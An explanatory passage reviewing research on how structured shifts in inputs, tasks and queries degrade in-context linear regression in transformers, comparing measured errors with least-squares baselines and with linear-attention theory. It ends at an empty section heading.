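# How small structured shifts in inputs or tasks degrade in-context learning in transformers, and by how much

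## In-context regression and how a shift and a drop are measured

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to answer a new question from worked examples in its input, while the network itself stays as it was. The networks in question are nearly always transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate the ability with vocabulary: given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model supplies "dog". With numbers it looks like this:

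(1, 0) → 2,  (0, 1) → 3,  (2, 1) → ?

If the rule is linear, it doubles the first coordinate, triples the second and adds the results, so the missing answer is 2·2 + 3·1 = 7. A transformer with the right training gives 7 or something very near it. The entire line is the prompt, its two solved pairs are the context, and the unsolved input at the end is the query. The network does this without any change to its parameters (the numbers set during training), and it will work from new pairs in the next prompt even if they follow a different rule.

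In-context learning has limits that appear when prompts stop resembling those used in training. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, concluded that "small, but structured, shifts in input or weight subspaces" can cause large losses of accuracy. Measuring the shifts and the losses requires some vocabulary, mostly from linear algebra, and an experimental setting simple enough to have exact answers.

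### The regression test bed

Many later experiments reuse a setting from Garg and colleagues. For each prompt, a computer draws a task vector w, a list of d = 20 coefficients, each from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). It draws each input x, also a list of 20 numbers, in the same way. Each answer is y = w·x, found by multiplying each coefficient by the matching coordinate and adding the products. The prompt shows k pairs of x and y, then a query. It doesn't include w, so the network has to infer w, or something equivalent, from the pairs. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls standard normal inputs the standard setup and lists four earlier papers that use them.

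The network is a GPT-2-style model, a small standard transformer that starts from random parameters and never meets any text. In the main experiments of Garg and colleagues it had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. At each of 500,000 steps the training program generated 64 fresh prompts, measured the squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer, and adjusted the parameters to shrink it. The network makes a prediction at every input in the prompt (after no examples, after one, and so on up to forty), so a single prompt trains it for all those context lengths together. For a given context length, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

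E[(f_θ(P) − w·x_query)²],

where f_θ(P) is the network's prediction for the prompt P, and E is the average over prompts from the training distribution. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, use an objective of this form to define what it means to train a model on in-context examples. It matters that the average runs over training prompts only. Two networks that agree on all of those and disagree on everything else get the same score, and the objective gives no reason to prefer either.

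The training distribution changed over time because Garg and colleagues used a curriculum to speed up training. At first, only five of the twenty input coordinates were non-zero and each prompt held eleven pairs. Every 2,000 steps, they let one more coordinate be non-zero and added two more pairs. On that schedule, all twenty coordinates were in use after 30,000 steps, so about 6 per cent of training used inputs with some coordinates fixed at zero.

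On new prompts of the same kind, the trained network's error is 0.02 after twenty examples and 0.0006 after forty, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Memorizing the training task vectors cannot explain this accuracy. Training involved some 32 million of them, and Garg and colleagues calculated that a network which looked up the best one for each new prompt would still have an error of about 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct task vectors. It came close to the original's accuracy, although looking up the best of those vectors would give an error of about 0.5. So the network does compute something from the examples, but these results do not establish what procedure it follows or over what range of prompts.

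Researchers like this artificial problem because they know the right answer to every query and the best method for finding it. They can also change one feature of the prompts and hold the rest fixed, which is hard to do with a language model because nobody can describe its training text exactly. But the problem is less realistic, and Hill and colleagues leave open whether findings from synthetic regression carry over to tasks such as translation or writing code.

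### Least squares as the yardstick

The best method is ordinary least squares (OLS), which fits a linear rule by choosing the coefficients that minimize the total squared error on the given examples. If the inputs are the rows of a matrix X and the answers form a column y, the solution is ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Suppose the true task vector is (2, −1) and the context holds two pairs, (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 1. The first pair fixes the first coefficient at 2. In the second pair the coefficients add up to 1, so the other one is −1. OLS therefore predicts 6 − 2 = 4 for the query (3, 2), which is correct. If the context instead holds pairs with very different inputs, (−50, 10) → −110 and (20, 40) → 0, the second pair implies that the first coefficient is minus twice the second. Substituting this into the first pair shows that 110 times the second coefficient equals −110. The coefficients are therefore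 still (2, −1), and the prediction for the query is still 4.

When the answers contain no noise, the true w fits every example with zero error. If the inputs also point in enough different directions, it is the only vector that does. This holds whether the inputs are long or short, and even if they are unlike any used before.

The proviso about directions matters for a context such as (1, 0) → 2 and (3, 0) → 6. Both inputs lie along the horizontal axis, so they carry no information about the second coefficient. The formula above cannot be used because XᵀX has no inverse, and the usual convention is to take the smallest coefficients that fit, in this case (2, 0). The query (5, 0) still gets its correct answer, 10, but the query (0, 1) gets 0 instead of −1. No method could avoid this failure, because the second coefficient might as easily have been +1, and zero is the guess with the smallest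 expected squared error. Garg and colleagues tested their transformer with queries at right angles to every example, and its error was close to 1, the best possible score on that test.

OLS takes input-output pairs and a query and returns a prediction, as the network does, so it serves as the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues remark that OLS can be viewed as an in-context learner for linear models. If the network had learned to perform OLS during training, it would be just as insensitive to where the inputs lie.

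Some other procedures predict well on the training inputs but fail after a shift. One of the baselines in Garg and colleagues estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ over the examples. With standard normal inputs, the average converges to w as examples accumulate. If every input is doubled, each product becomes four times as large, because x enters it both directly and through y. The average then converges to 4w, and every prediction is four times too large. This rule learns from its context without changing any parameter, but it works only for inputs of one scale. A network that fails after a shift is therefore not running OLS in full generality, though it may still be learning from its examples by some narrower rule.

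OLS is the best method only when the answers are free of noise and the task vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Garg and colleagues trained another network on sparse tasks, in which only three of the twenty coefficients differ from zero. After ten examples its error was 0.09, whereas OLS would have an error of about 0.5 because ten examples cover half the directions. Good performance on a training distribution requires some dependence on that distribution. The network did better than OLS because it exploited the sparsity of its training tasks, and it would have no such advantage on a dense task vector.

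### Directions, subspaces and angles

Inputs and task vectors are lists of twenty numbers, and each can be seen as an arrow from the origin in twenty-dimensional space. A three-dimensional room is enough to picture what follows. If the origin is a point on the floor and the floor extends forever, then adding two arrows that lie on the floor, or scaling one of them, gives another arrow on the floor. A set of arrows with this property is called a subspace. The ceiling is not a subspace because it does not contain the origin.

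The span of a set of arrows is every arrow that scaling and adding them can produce. A single arrow spans a line. Two arrows that are not on the same line span a plane, and adding a third arrow in that plane does not enlarge the span. In the failed example above, the inputs (1, 0) and (3, 0) spanned only a line, and the query (0, 1) lay outside it.

The projection of an arrow onto the floor is its shadow under a light directly overhead. The shadow leaves out the arrow's upright part, which lies along the vertical line through the origin. That line is the floor's orthogonal complement, meaning all the directions at right angles to the floor. Every arrow is the sum of its shadow and its upright part, and by Pythagoras its squared length is the sum of their squared lengths.

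A ten-dimensional subspace of a twenty-dimensional space has a ten-dimensional orthogonal complement. To construct such pairs, Hill and colleagues draw ten random vectors, replace them with ten perpendicular unit vectors that have the same span, and use these to build a matrix P that projects any vector onto that span. The matrix I − P, where I is the identity matrix, projects onto the complement. A standard normal input has an expected squared length of 20, and its projection onto each subspace has an expected squared length of 10.

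Principal angles measure how far one subspace is turned away from another. Two lines have one principal angle, the ordinary angle between them. Two planes in three-dimensional space have two. The pages of a half-open book, for example, share the spine, so their smaller principal angle is 0° and the larger is the angle between the pages. Two ten-dimensional subspaces have ten principal angles. If all ten equal θ, a fraction sin²θ of the squared length of any vector in the second subspace lies outside the first. That is a quarter of it at 30°, half at 45° and all of it at 90°.

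### Which part of the prompt moves

A prompt is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that training used, and out-of-distribution if it does not. There are several ways to leave. Zhang and colleagues separate them by asking which distribution differs from which:

| Kind of shift | The two things that differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | inputs at test time and inputs in training | every input is three times as long |
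| Task shift | rules at test time and rules in training | task vectors come from directions absent in training |
| Query shift | the query and the context inputs of the same prompt | the query is at right angles to every example |

A query shift is a mismatch between the context inputs and the query in one prompt, though each input may be ordinary on its own. In one test, Garg and colleagues gave all context inputs the same pattern of plus and minus signs and let the query have any pattern. Training could have produced every vector in such a prompt, so only the combination is unusual. Query shifts can also be covariate shifts, and they classed this test as both because inputs that share a sign pattern do not follow the training distribution as a group.

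From here on, "task shift" means a change in the distribution of the vectors w that leaves y = w·x intact. This definition is narrower than that of Zhang and colleagues, who, like Garg and colleagues, also count noise in the answers as a change of the function. A task shift does not change the inputs, so it can affect the network only through the answers in the context.

Hill and colleagues use "weight subspace" to mean a set of directions from which the task vectors come. In their experiments, the computer draws a vector in all twenty dimensions and projects it onto ten of them. The weights here are the coefficients of the regression, as in statistics, although machine-learning researchers also use the word for a network's parameters. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout the test. Changing them, for instance by deleting some directions from them, is a different intervention, because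 it alters the function that turns prompts into predictions and can leave every prompt unchanged.

### How far the prompt has moved

One way to measure a shift is by the share of directions that changed, but "half the directions" can refer to two different shifts. If training used ten of twenty dimensions and the test uses all twenty, half of the test directions are new. If the test uses only the orthogonal complement of the training subspace, all of the test directions are new, although they make up half of the whole space.

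The angle is a finer measure, since a subspace can turn gradually from 0° to 90°. Scale is independent of both, because an input can become longer or shorter without changing direction. Garg and colleagues multiplied inputs by factors from 1/3 to 3, and did the same to task vectors in a separate test. Hill and colleagues multiplied inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. A single factor can't describe every covariate shift, because a shift can stretch some directions while shrinking others.

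Some experiments change an input's direction and size at once. Hill and colleagues split each input into a part in the training subspace and a part in its complement, then add the two with weights t and 1 − t. At t = 1 the input lies entirely in the training subspace, and at t = 0 it lies entirely in the complement. The typical input tilts away from the training subspace by about 6° at t = 0.9 and by 45° at t = 0.5. But at t = 0.5 the blend is half the original input, and its expected squared length is 5, compared with 10 at t = 0 or t = 1. The error at t = 0.5 therefore reflects both changes.

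### How much accuracy is lost

The most common measure of a drop in performance is the error after the shift divided by the in-distribution error. This ratio doesn't show how large the error is relative to the correct answers. Suppose, for example, that the correct answers have a mean square of 20, and a network's mean squared error rises from 0.00004 on familiar prompts to 0.4 after a shift. The error has grown 10,000-fold, but it is only 2% of 20, so the network still accounts for 98% of the variation in the answers. Either figure alone would give an incomplete picture of the drop.

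The two per cent is the normalised error, which is the mean squared error divided by the mean square of the correct answers. Always predicting zero scores 1, so a score above 1 is worse than always predicting zero. Because the error is squared, a low score makes the misses look somewhat smaller than they are. An error of 0.02 means a typical miss is about 14 per cent of the size of a typical answer, since the square root of 0.02 is about 0.14.

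Papers normalise squared error differently. Garg and colleagues divide it by d = 20, the mean square of w·x when both vectors are standard normal. Hill and colleagues report raw squared error. When they project the inputs onto ten dimensions, the mean square of the correct answers falls to 10, so a raw error of 5 is a normalised error of 0.5 on those prompts but 0.25 on full-dimensional ones. Comparing raw errors from different subspaces therefore requires converting them first.

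The normalised error can mislead as well, because some prompts do not contain the answer. With fewer examples than dimensions, part of a typical query lies outside the span of the context, and OLS itself has an expected normalised error of 1 − k/d, or 0.5 after ten examples in twenty dimensions. A third measure allows for this: the gap between the network's error and the error of OLS on the same prompt. Three invented networks, with normalised errors, show how the measures come apart:

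| Network | Error before | Error after | Ratio | OLS error after | Gap to OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

Network A is the one from the example above. Network B has become almost useless on prompts that OLS solves exactly, even though its ratio is by far the smallest. Network C's queries are at right angles to the context, so no method could have answered them better, although the network seems to have collapsed.

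The gap between a network's error and that of OLS should be measured as a difference, not a ratio. On noiseless prompts with enough examples, the true error of OLS is zero, and the tiny value a computer reports comes from rounding. The ratio can then be a million or a billion depending on the computer's numerical precision.

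## Changing the inputs of a model trained on every direction

In 2022, Garg and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style network on inputs spread evenly over all twenty dimensions, so no test input could point in a direction missing from training. Tests could still confine the inputs to fewer dimensions, rescale them, or draw the query from a different region than the examples. They tested the trained network on eight kinds of altered prompt and concluded that it had learned linear regression "to some generality". It failed most clearly when they rescaled the inputs. Later theory explains this failure exactly for a much simpler network, but only roughly for theirs.

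### Shifts that did little damage

In every test except rescaling, Garg and colleagues kept the expected squared length of an input at 20, its value in training. Three of the tests gave these normalised errors:

| Prompts | After 20 examples | After 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| All inputs from a random ten-dimensional subspace | 0.0014 | 0.00057 |
| Context inputs share one pattern of signs, query does not | 0.062 | 0.004 |
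| Query repeats one of the context inputs | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

In the subspace test, every input after the first ten is a combination of earlier ones, whereas in a standard prompt each of the first twenty inputs adds a new direction. A method that treated the redundant examples as new information would get the coefficients wrong. After ten examples, where OLS reaches zero error, the network's error was 0.036, and it kept falling with more examples. Garg and colleagues infer that the network has some valid way of separating out what each input adds.

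The test with shared signs rules out a cruder explanation of the network's success, that it averages the answers of the examples nearest the query. Even the nearest examples are far away in this test, and that method does badly. Garg and colleagues describe the network as unaffected by the mismatch, which is a little generous. Its error is three times the usual value after twenty examples and almost seven times after forty, though 0.004 is still a small error.

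They also added noise with a variance of 1 to the answers in the context, whose mean square was 20. The network stayed close to OLS except near twenty examples. Its error showed the bump typical of OLS when there are about as many examples as unknowns and the fit absorbs all the noise. Ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, would have been more accurate, but learning it would not have lowered the network's error in training, where the answers had no noise.

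Skewed inputs were harder for the network. Garg and colleagues chose twenty perpendicular directions at random and made the variance along the i-th one proportional to 1/i². They kept the total variance at 20, so it was about 12.5 in the first direction and 0.03 in the last, instead of 1 in each. The network matched OLS for the first ten examples. After that, the network's error levelled off while the error of OLS kept falling, though in most cases the network's error was less than half that of the nearest-neighbour method.

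### Longer and shorter inputs

The rescaling tests gave these errors after forty examples:

| Factor | Inputs rescaled | Task vector rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.0012 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.0278 |

Garg and colleagues divide squared errors by 20, but they do not say whether they also divide by the square of the scaling factor, as the normalised error requires. If they did not, the table needs correcting, and the true normalised error is 2.7 for inputs cut to a third, which is worse than always predicting zero, and only 0.064 for tripled inputs.

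Tripling the inputs has the same effect on the answers as tripling the task vector, so any correction to one column applies to the other. The columns can therefore be compared without knowing the correction. At every factor, rescaling the inputs did 16 to 250 times as much harm as rescaling the task vector.

Only around five of the roughly 1.3 billion inputs drawn in training would have been as long as a typical doubled input, even though a normal distribution gives some probability to every length. A whole prompt of such inputs would never have turned up. Rescaling only the query was much less harmful, and the error grew little when the query's length was scaled by a factor between 1/16 and 2.

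Garg and colleagues compared models of three sizes, from 0.2 to 9.5 million parameters. The larger models had lower errors on most altered prompts, but errors on rescaled inputs showed no clear trend with size. Errors on rescaled inputs also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed, even in ten dimensions, presumably because the training objective doesn't fully determine how a model behaves on those inputs.

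### Inputs with a new centre

In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) argued for harsher tests, using prompts that almost never occur in training, because equally well-trained models can differ on them. They trained models on ten-dimensional standard normal inputs, then tested them with the mean of every coordinate moved from 0 to 2 or 4, shifts they called mild and severe.

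Even the mild shift more than doubles the typical length of an input, from 3.2 to 7.1, and puts about four fifths of its squared length into the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The severe shift raises the length to 13. OLS still recovers the coefficients exactly from ten noiseless examples under either shift.

The comparison included a simpler design, which processes each example separately, averages the results, and combines the average with the query. The order of the examples affects neither this network nor OLS, so the design suits the problem well. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers still did better on ordinary prompts. Under the mild shift, the transformers lost accuracy gradually while the simpler networks became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither kind learned from its context. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also found that a model's rank on ordinary prompts did not predict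 its rank on shifted ones.

### The formula that one layer learns

None of these experiments shows what the networks compute. Zhang and colleagues worked that out for a single layer of linear attention, which is small enough to solve by hand.

An attention layer gives every example a score that measures how well it matches the query, and then combines the examples according to their scores. In an ordinary transformer, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Linear attention omits this step and uses the scores directly. For a prompt with M examples, the part of the layer that matters for the prediction comes down to

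ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ (xᵢᵀ A x_query),

where A is a table of d × d numbers that training adjusts. It belongs to the network's parameters, so it is the same for every prompt.

The best choice of A follows from a short calculation. Each answer is yᵢ = xᵢᵀw, and substituting this into the formula gives

ŷ = x_queryᵀ A S w,  where S = (1/M) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The matrix S describes how the inputs in this prompt spread over the different directions. As the prompt gets longer, S approaches Λ, the covariance matrix of the input distribution, which holds the variance in each direction and the correlations between coordinates. The prediction equals the correct answer, x_queryᵀw, for every query and every task only if A is the inverse of S. For long prompts, that means A = Λ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance of the training inputs.

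Training does arrive at this solution. Zhang and colleagues analysed gradient flow, an idealized form of training with unlimited prompts and infinitely small steps, and proved that from suitable starting values it reaches the best possible A, although the error surface is not bowl-shaped and might have trapped it elsewhere. For training prompts with N examples, the result is

A = Γ⁻¹,  Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I,

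where tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances. The additional terms make the predictions smaller, which is sensible when S is only a rough estimate of Λ, and they vanish as N grows.

The OLS prediction has nearly the same form, x_queryᵀ S⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ, with S⁻¹ in place of the trained layer's Γ⁻¹. OLS estimates the spread of the inputs from each prompt and corrects for it, while the trained layer always corrects for the spread that was typical in training.

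It is also much less accurate than the 12-layer network, even with no shift. With standard normal inputs in twenty dimensions and forty examples per prompt in training and testing, the error formula of Zhang and colleagues gives a normalised error of 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for the network of Garg and colleagues. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes prompts of roughly 2,100 examples.

### Which shifts cancel

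The derivation doesn't depend on where w comes from. If A cancels S, the prediction is right for any task vector, including one a thousand times longer than those in training. The formula is linear in the answers, so multiplying w by a number multiplies the prediction by the same number and leaves the normalised error unchanged. Noise in the answers averages out over a long context. Even if the rule isn't linear, the layer comes close to the best linear approximation of the rule. Larger networks are not completely robust to task shifts, and their accuracy collapses when the coefficients grow large enough.

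For a similar reason, query shifts of any kind do no harm when the context is long. The query enters the formula once, at the front, and the product AS does not depend on it. When the context is short, S covers only some of the directions, and the layer cannot make a useful prediction for a query that points elsewhere.

A covariate shift changes S but not A. If the test inputs have covariance Λ′, the prediction for a long prompt becomes x_queryᵀΛ⁻¹Λ′w, and the two matrices no longer cancel. With standard normal training inputs and long prompts, A is close to the identity matrix. The layer then becomes the averaging rule that Garg and colleagues used as a baseline, and doubling every input makes its predictions four times too large, as it does for that baseline.

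In general, if the variance in every direction is c times what it was in training, every prediction is c times too large. The miss is then c − 1 times the correct answer, and the normalised error is (c − 1)²:

| Variance factor c | Inputs longer by | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 25% |
| 2 | 41% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 900% |

Zhang and colleagues use c for the factor on the inputs themselves, so their predictions grow by a factor of c². Making inputs 41 per cent longer doubles their variance, and the layer then does no better than always predicting zero. The figures assume long prompts, but with standard normal training inputs and equally long prompts in training and testing, doubling the variance gives a normalised error of exactly 1 at any prompt length. Scaling inputs down does less damage, because the predictions shrink towards zero and the error cannot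 exceed 1.

Zhang and colleagues observe that the transformers of Garg and colleagues failed in the same way. The direction of the failure is the same, but its size is very different. In the subspace test, where squared length stayed at 20 while the number of dimensions halved, the variance in each remaining direction doubled, and this is the case c = 2. The table sets the formula beside the network's measured errors, with a range where the normalisation is uncertain:

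| Change to the inputs | One layer, long prompts | 12-layer network, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-dimensional subspace | 1 | 0.00057 |
| Cut to a third | 0.79 | 0.30 to 2.7 |
| Halved | 0.56 | 0.013 to 0.052 |
| Doubled | 9 | 0.011 to 0.043 |
| Tripled | 64 | 0.064 to 0.58 |

The formula gives an error of about 84 for the skewed inputs and about 1,300 for the mild shift of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz. The larger transformers had far smaller errors, so they must adjust to the inputs they are given, though only over a limited range. The formula is therefore better for explaining why training on a single input distribution makes a model prone to this failure than for predicting how large the error will be.

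### Training on many covariances

An obvious remedy is to vary the input distribution during training. For each training prompt, Zhang and colleagues drew a new variance for every coordinate from the exponential distribution with mean 1, so some coordinates varied a lot and others hardly at all.

This does not work for the linear layer, because it has one A for all prompts. If a coordinate has variance λ in the current prompt and the matching entry of A is a, the layer multiplies that coordinate's contribution by aλ, which should be 1, but no single a achieves this for every λ. Minimizing the average error in training gives a = E[λ²]/E[λ³]. For the exponential distribution these averages are 2 and 6, so a = 1/3, and the average prediction is a third of the correct answer. The value is this low because coordinates with a large variance also contribute most to the squared error, and a larger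 a would overshoot more on them.

Varied training helps somewhat. On such prompts, the formula gives a normalised error of 3 for a layer trained on a single covariance and 1/3 for one trained on the mixture. Longer prompts would remove the remaining error for OLS, but they don't for this layer, because it cannot divide by the variance in the prompt, however varied its training data.

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models, which have many layers and softmax attention, in twenty dimensions. They trained some on the fixed covariance and others on varied covariances, then tested both on random covariances scaled by 1, 4 or 9. The models trained on the fixed covariance performed adequately at scale 1 but failed at 4 and 9. Those trained on varied covariances did better at 4 and 9, but at 9 they still did worse than OLS.

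These tests were more severe than the doubling and tripling of Garg and colleagues, which also multiply the variance by 4 and 9. The largest of twenty exponential draws averages 3.6, so one direction typically has about fourteen times its training variance at scale 4 and about thirty-two times at scale 9.

In the experiments, the error also jumped when test prompts held more examples than the training prompts, a shift unrelated to the inputs' covariance. This happened under both kinds of training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the network's position markers, which it learns separately for each place in the prompt. Markers for places beyond the training length keep their random initial values.

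### Resetting the attention temperature

If a uniform stretch makes every prediction c times too large, dividing the attention scores by c would repair the linear layer without retraining. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) proposes a similar correction for softmax attention, which already divides its scores by a number called the attention temperature before the softmax step. A higher temperature spreads attention more evenly. (This is different from the "temperature" setting that controls how varied a chatbot's replies are.) Designers normally fix the attention temperature, but Demir and Doğan reset it at test time.

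To find the best value, they replace softmax with an approximation that still makes the shares add up to 1 but allows an exact calculation in the limit of many dimensions and long prompts. The mean squared error then depends on the temperature τ as

P/τ² − Q/τ + R,

where P, Q and R come from the network's parameters and from the test distributions of inputs, tasks and noise. This is a quadratic in 1/τ, and its minimum lies at τ = 2P/Q. Suppose training used standard normal inputs and task vectors, and the test inputs have variance a, the task vectors variance b and the noise variance σ². For a prompt of length l the best temperature is then approximately

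τ = a + (σ²/b + a·d)/l.

For long prompts, the term a·d/l vanishes and only a remains, so doubling the input variance doubles the optimal temperature, in agreement with the linear formula. The a·d/l term is the same shrinkage as in the Γ of Zhang and colleagues, but here it is matched to the test inputs.

In the long-prompt limit, the correction reduces the error at c = 2 from 100 per cent to zero. Demir and Doğan checked their theory in simulations with fifty dimensions. Under a change of input covariance, the model with the reset temperature returned to the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal estimator, the best method when the true distributions are known.

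The simulated model, however, was a simplified transformer with approximate softmax, none of the processing layers that normally follow attention, and parameters that Demir and Doğan set by formula to imitate ridge regression. According to their analysis, changing the mean of the inputs does not affect this model, but the full transformers of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz failed when the mean moved far enough. The approximation evidently leaves out something that matters in larger networks.

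A single temperature also cannot fully correct a shift that affects directions differently. For the skewed inputs of Garg and colleagues, the best single divisor in the linear formula lowers the layer's error from 84 to 0.28, which is still far above the error of OLS. Calculating that divisor requires the covariance of the test inputs, the spread of the test tasks and the noise level, which a user facing an unexpected shift may not know.

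For language models, Demir and Doğan instead set the temperature by a rule of thumb, in proportion to the variance of the attention scores divided by their mean. They tested it on the seven-billion-parameter model Llama2-7B, using science questions whose worked examples included wrong but related answers. Resetting the temperature raised the share of exactly correct replies, and the best temperature rose with the proportion of wrong answers. This supports adjusting the temperature when examples are noisy, but it is not evidence about covariate shift in language models, because only the answers in the examples had changed.

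### Unusual data in training as well as testing

Cao, Trinh and colleagues reported a more optimistic result in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (March 2026). They replaced the usual normal distributions with skewed inputs, inputs that depend on the previous input, coefficients that are always positive, and several kinds of non-normal noise. In every case, GPT-2-style transformers matched or beat OLS, ridge regression and methods that minimize absolute errors.

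The changes that the paper calls distribution shifts are departures from the textbook assumptions, not from the training data. Cao and colleagues state of the input experiments that "all models are trained and evaluated in-distribution", and none of their main results comes from testing a model on a distribution it wasn't trained on. Their models were trained for half a million steps on the same kind of inputs used in the test, whereas the network of Garg and colleagues was given skewed inputs only at test time.

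This view fits the results. When only the inputs were unusual, the transformers did about as well as OLS and no better. They did better than OLS when the coefficients followed an exponential distribution, whose values are all positive and average 1. Before seeing any examples, a model that has learned this average can estimate every coefficient as 1, which halves the error of predicting zero if the inputs are centred on zero. OLS doesn't use the average and has to estimate the coefficients from the examples alone. When task vectors were spread evenly over all directions, there was no such regularity to learn, and the advantage disappeared.

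Some of the transformer's advantage under noise may have an equally simple source. As defined in the paper, four of the five noise distributions have a positive mean, so the answers are too high on average by a constant amount. The classical methods in the comparison fit a rule with no constant term and cannot remove that offset, while a transformer can learn it in training. The fifth distribution produces extreme outliers but is symmetric, so it allows a fairer comparison. Under that noise, the transformer's error fell as examples accumulated, while the errors of OLS and ridge regression did not.

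Hill and colleagues found that mild shifts between training and testing can substantially degrade a transformer's performance. Cao and colleagues cite this finding, and their own experiments do not contradict it.

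## Training on half of the input or task directions

Garg and colleagues trained a network on all twenty directions and found that it still worked on prompts from only ten. In July 2025, Hill and colleagues instead trained networks on ten directions and tested them on the other ten, and on all twenty. The claim about "small, but structured" shifts rests mainly on these experiments, which they presented at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

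Training on half of the directions was meant to test a hypothesis from *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), that transformers implement standard learning algorithms in their activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt. The paper proved that a transformer can in principle carry out gradient descent or ridge regression on a linear problem, and reported that trained networks closely match the predictions of both methods and of exact least squares. But procedures that agree on familiar prompts may disagree on unfamiliar ones. A network that had learned least squares from ten of the twenty directions should also handle the other ten.

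### Two ways to leave out half the directions

The setting was the usual one, with twenty dimensions, forty examples, noiseless answers and a 12-layer GPT-2-style model trained for 500,000 steps. Training two or three times as long made no appreciable difference, so the failures are not a symptom of stopping too early. Hill and colleagues chose a random ten-dimensional subspace, here called A, and its orthogonal complement, B. They then trained three networks:

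| Network | Inputs in training | Task vectors in training |
|---|---|---|
| Input-restricted | only from A | all twenty dimensions |
| Task-restricted | all twenty dimensions | only from A |
| Unrestricted | all twenty dimensions | all twenty dimensions |

When the training inputs lie in A, the B part of the task vector never affects an answer. When the training task vectors lie in A, the inputs still vary in all directions, but only their A part affects the answer, so a network can do perfectly well in training while ignoring the B half of every input.

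For comparison, Hill and colleagues ran OLS, ridge regression, gradient descent, a Bayesian method that averages the predictions of many plausible task vectors, and a version of ridge regression that can fit curves. None of these methods has information about A. They show how well a learner does if it treats all directions alike, which differs from the best possible score on the training distribution.

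The input-restricted network predicted well on new prompts with inputs from A. Its error rose steeply on inputs from B, and it also failed on inputs from the full space. OLS solved all of these prompts once it had enough examples. Hill and colleagues plot the errors as curves but don't tabulate them. In their scatter plot of single prompts from A and B, the squared error, averaged over all positions in the prompt, reaches almost 30, while the correct answers have a mean square of 10. Even a network that always predicts zero would produce a few errors that high, because some task vectors are much longer than average.

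The task-restricted network followed nearly the same pattern. It did well on tasks from A and much worse on tasks from B, even though the inputs in both tests came from the training distribution.

### Blending the trained and untrained parts

Hill and colleagues tested the range between A and B with blended inputs, which give weight t to the A part and 1 − t to the B part. The input-restricted network's error rose gradually as t fell from 1 to 0. They compared the network with OLS applied to only the A part of each input, with the answers unchanged. This baseline represents a network that has learned least squares perfectly within A and uses no other part of the input.

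The expected error of the baseline follows from a short calculation. The B part of an input contributes an amount to the answer whose mean square is 10(1 − t)². For a method that uses only the A part, this contribution is noise. If OLS fits q coefficients to k examples with noise of variance σ², its expected squared error on a new answer is

σ²·(1 + q/(k − q − 1)).

The 1 stands for the noise in the new answer itself, and the fraction for the noise that has leaked into the coefficients. With ten coefficients and forty examples, the error is

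10(1 − t)²·(1 + 10/29) ≈ 13.4·(1 − t)².

At t = 0.9 this comes to 0.13. The answers have a mean square of 10(0.9² + 0.1²) = 8.2, so the normalised error is 0.016. For other blends:

| t | Typical tilt away from A | Mean square of answers | Error of OLS on the A part | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6° | 8.2 | 0.13 | 0.016 |
| 0.75 | 18° | 6.25 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
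| 0.5 | 45° | 5 | 3.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 72° | 6.25 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

OLS on the complete inputs would have no error in any of these rows.

The network's curve did not match the baseline's, so Hill and colleagues rightly conclude that the network isn't simply running OLS on the A part of the input. But the gap doesn't establish that the B part disrupts the network's calculation, because blending also shortens the A part, by a tenth at t = 0.9 and by half at t = 0.5. In the single layer of linear attention that Zhang and colleagues analysed, shortening by a tenth would by itself cause an error of 0.29, more than twice the baseline's 0.13.

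Larger networks tolerate short inputs much better. When Garg and colleagues halved all inputs, their network's normalised error after forty examples was at most about 0.05, far below the 0.67 that the baseline loses at t = 0.5. Shrinkage therefore probably explains little of the gap in the middle of the range, if the gap there is wide. Near t = 0.9, the baseline's error is so small that even a slight sensitivity to length could matter. Dividing every blended input by √(t² + (1 − t)²) would have kept the expected squared length constant and removed most of the doubt about whether shrinkage contributes to the gap.

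Hill and colleagues tested input scale separately, on networks trained in all twenty dimensions. The error of a network trained on one scale grew rapidly as they moved the scale away from its training value, while the errors of OLS and ridge regression stayed almost constant. Training on a mixture of inputs at one, two and three times the standard scale substantially reduced the network's increase in error.

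### Input directions that training never reached

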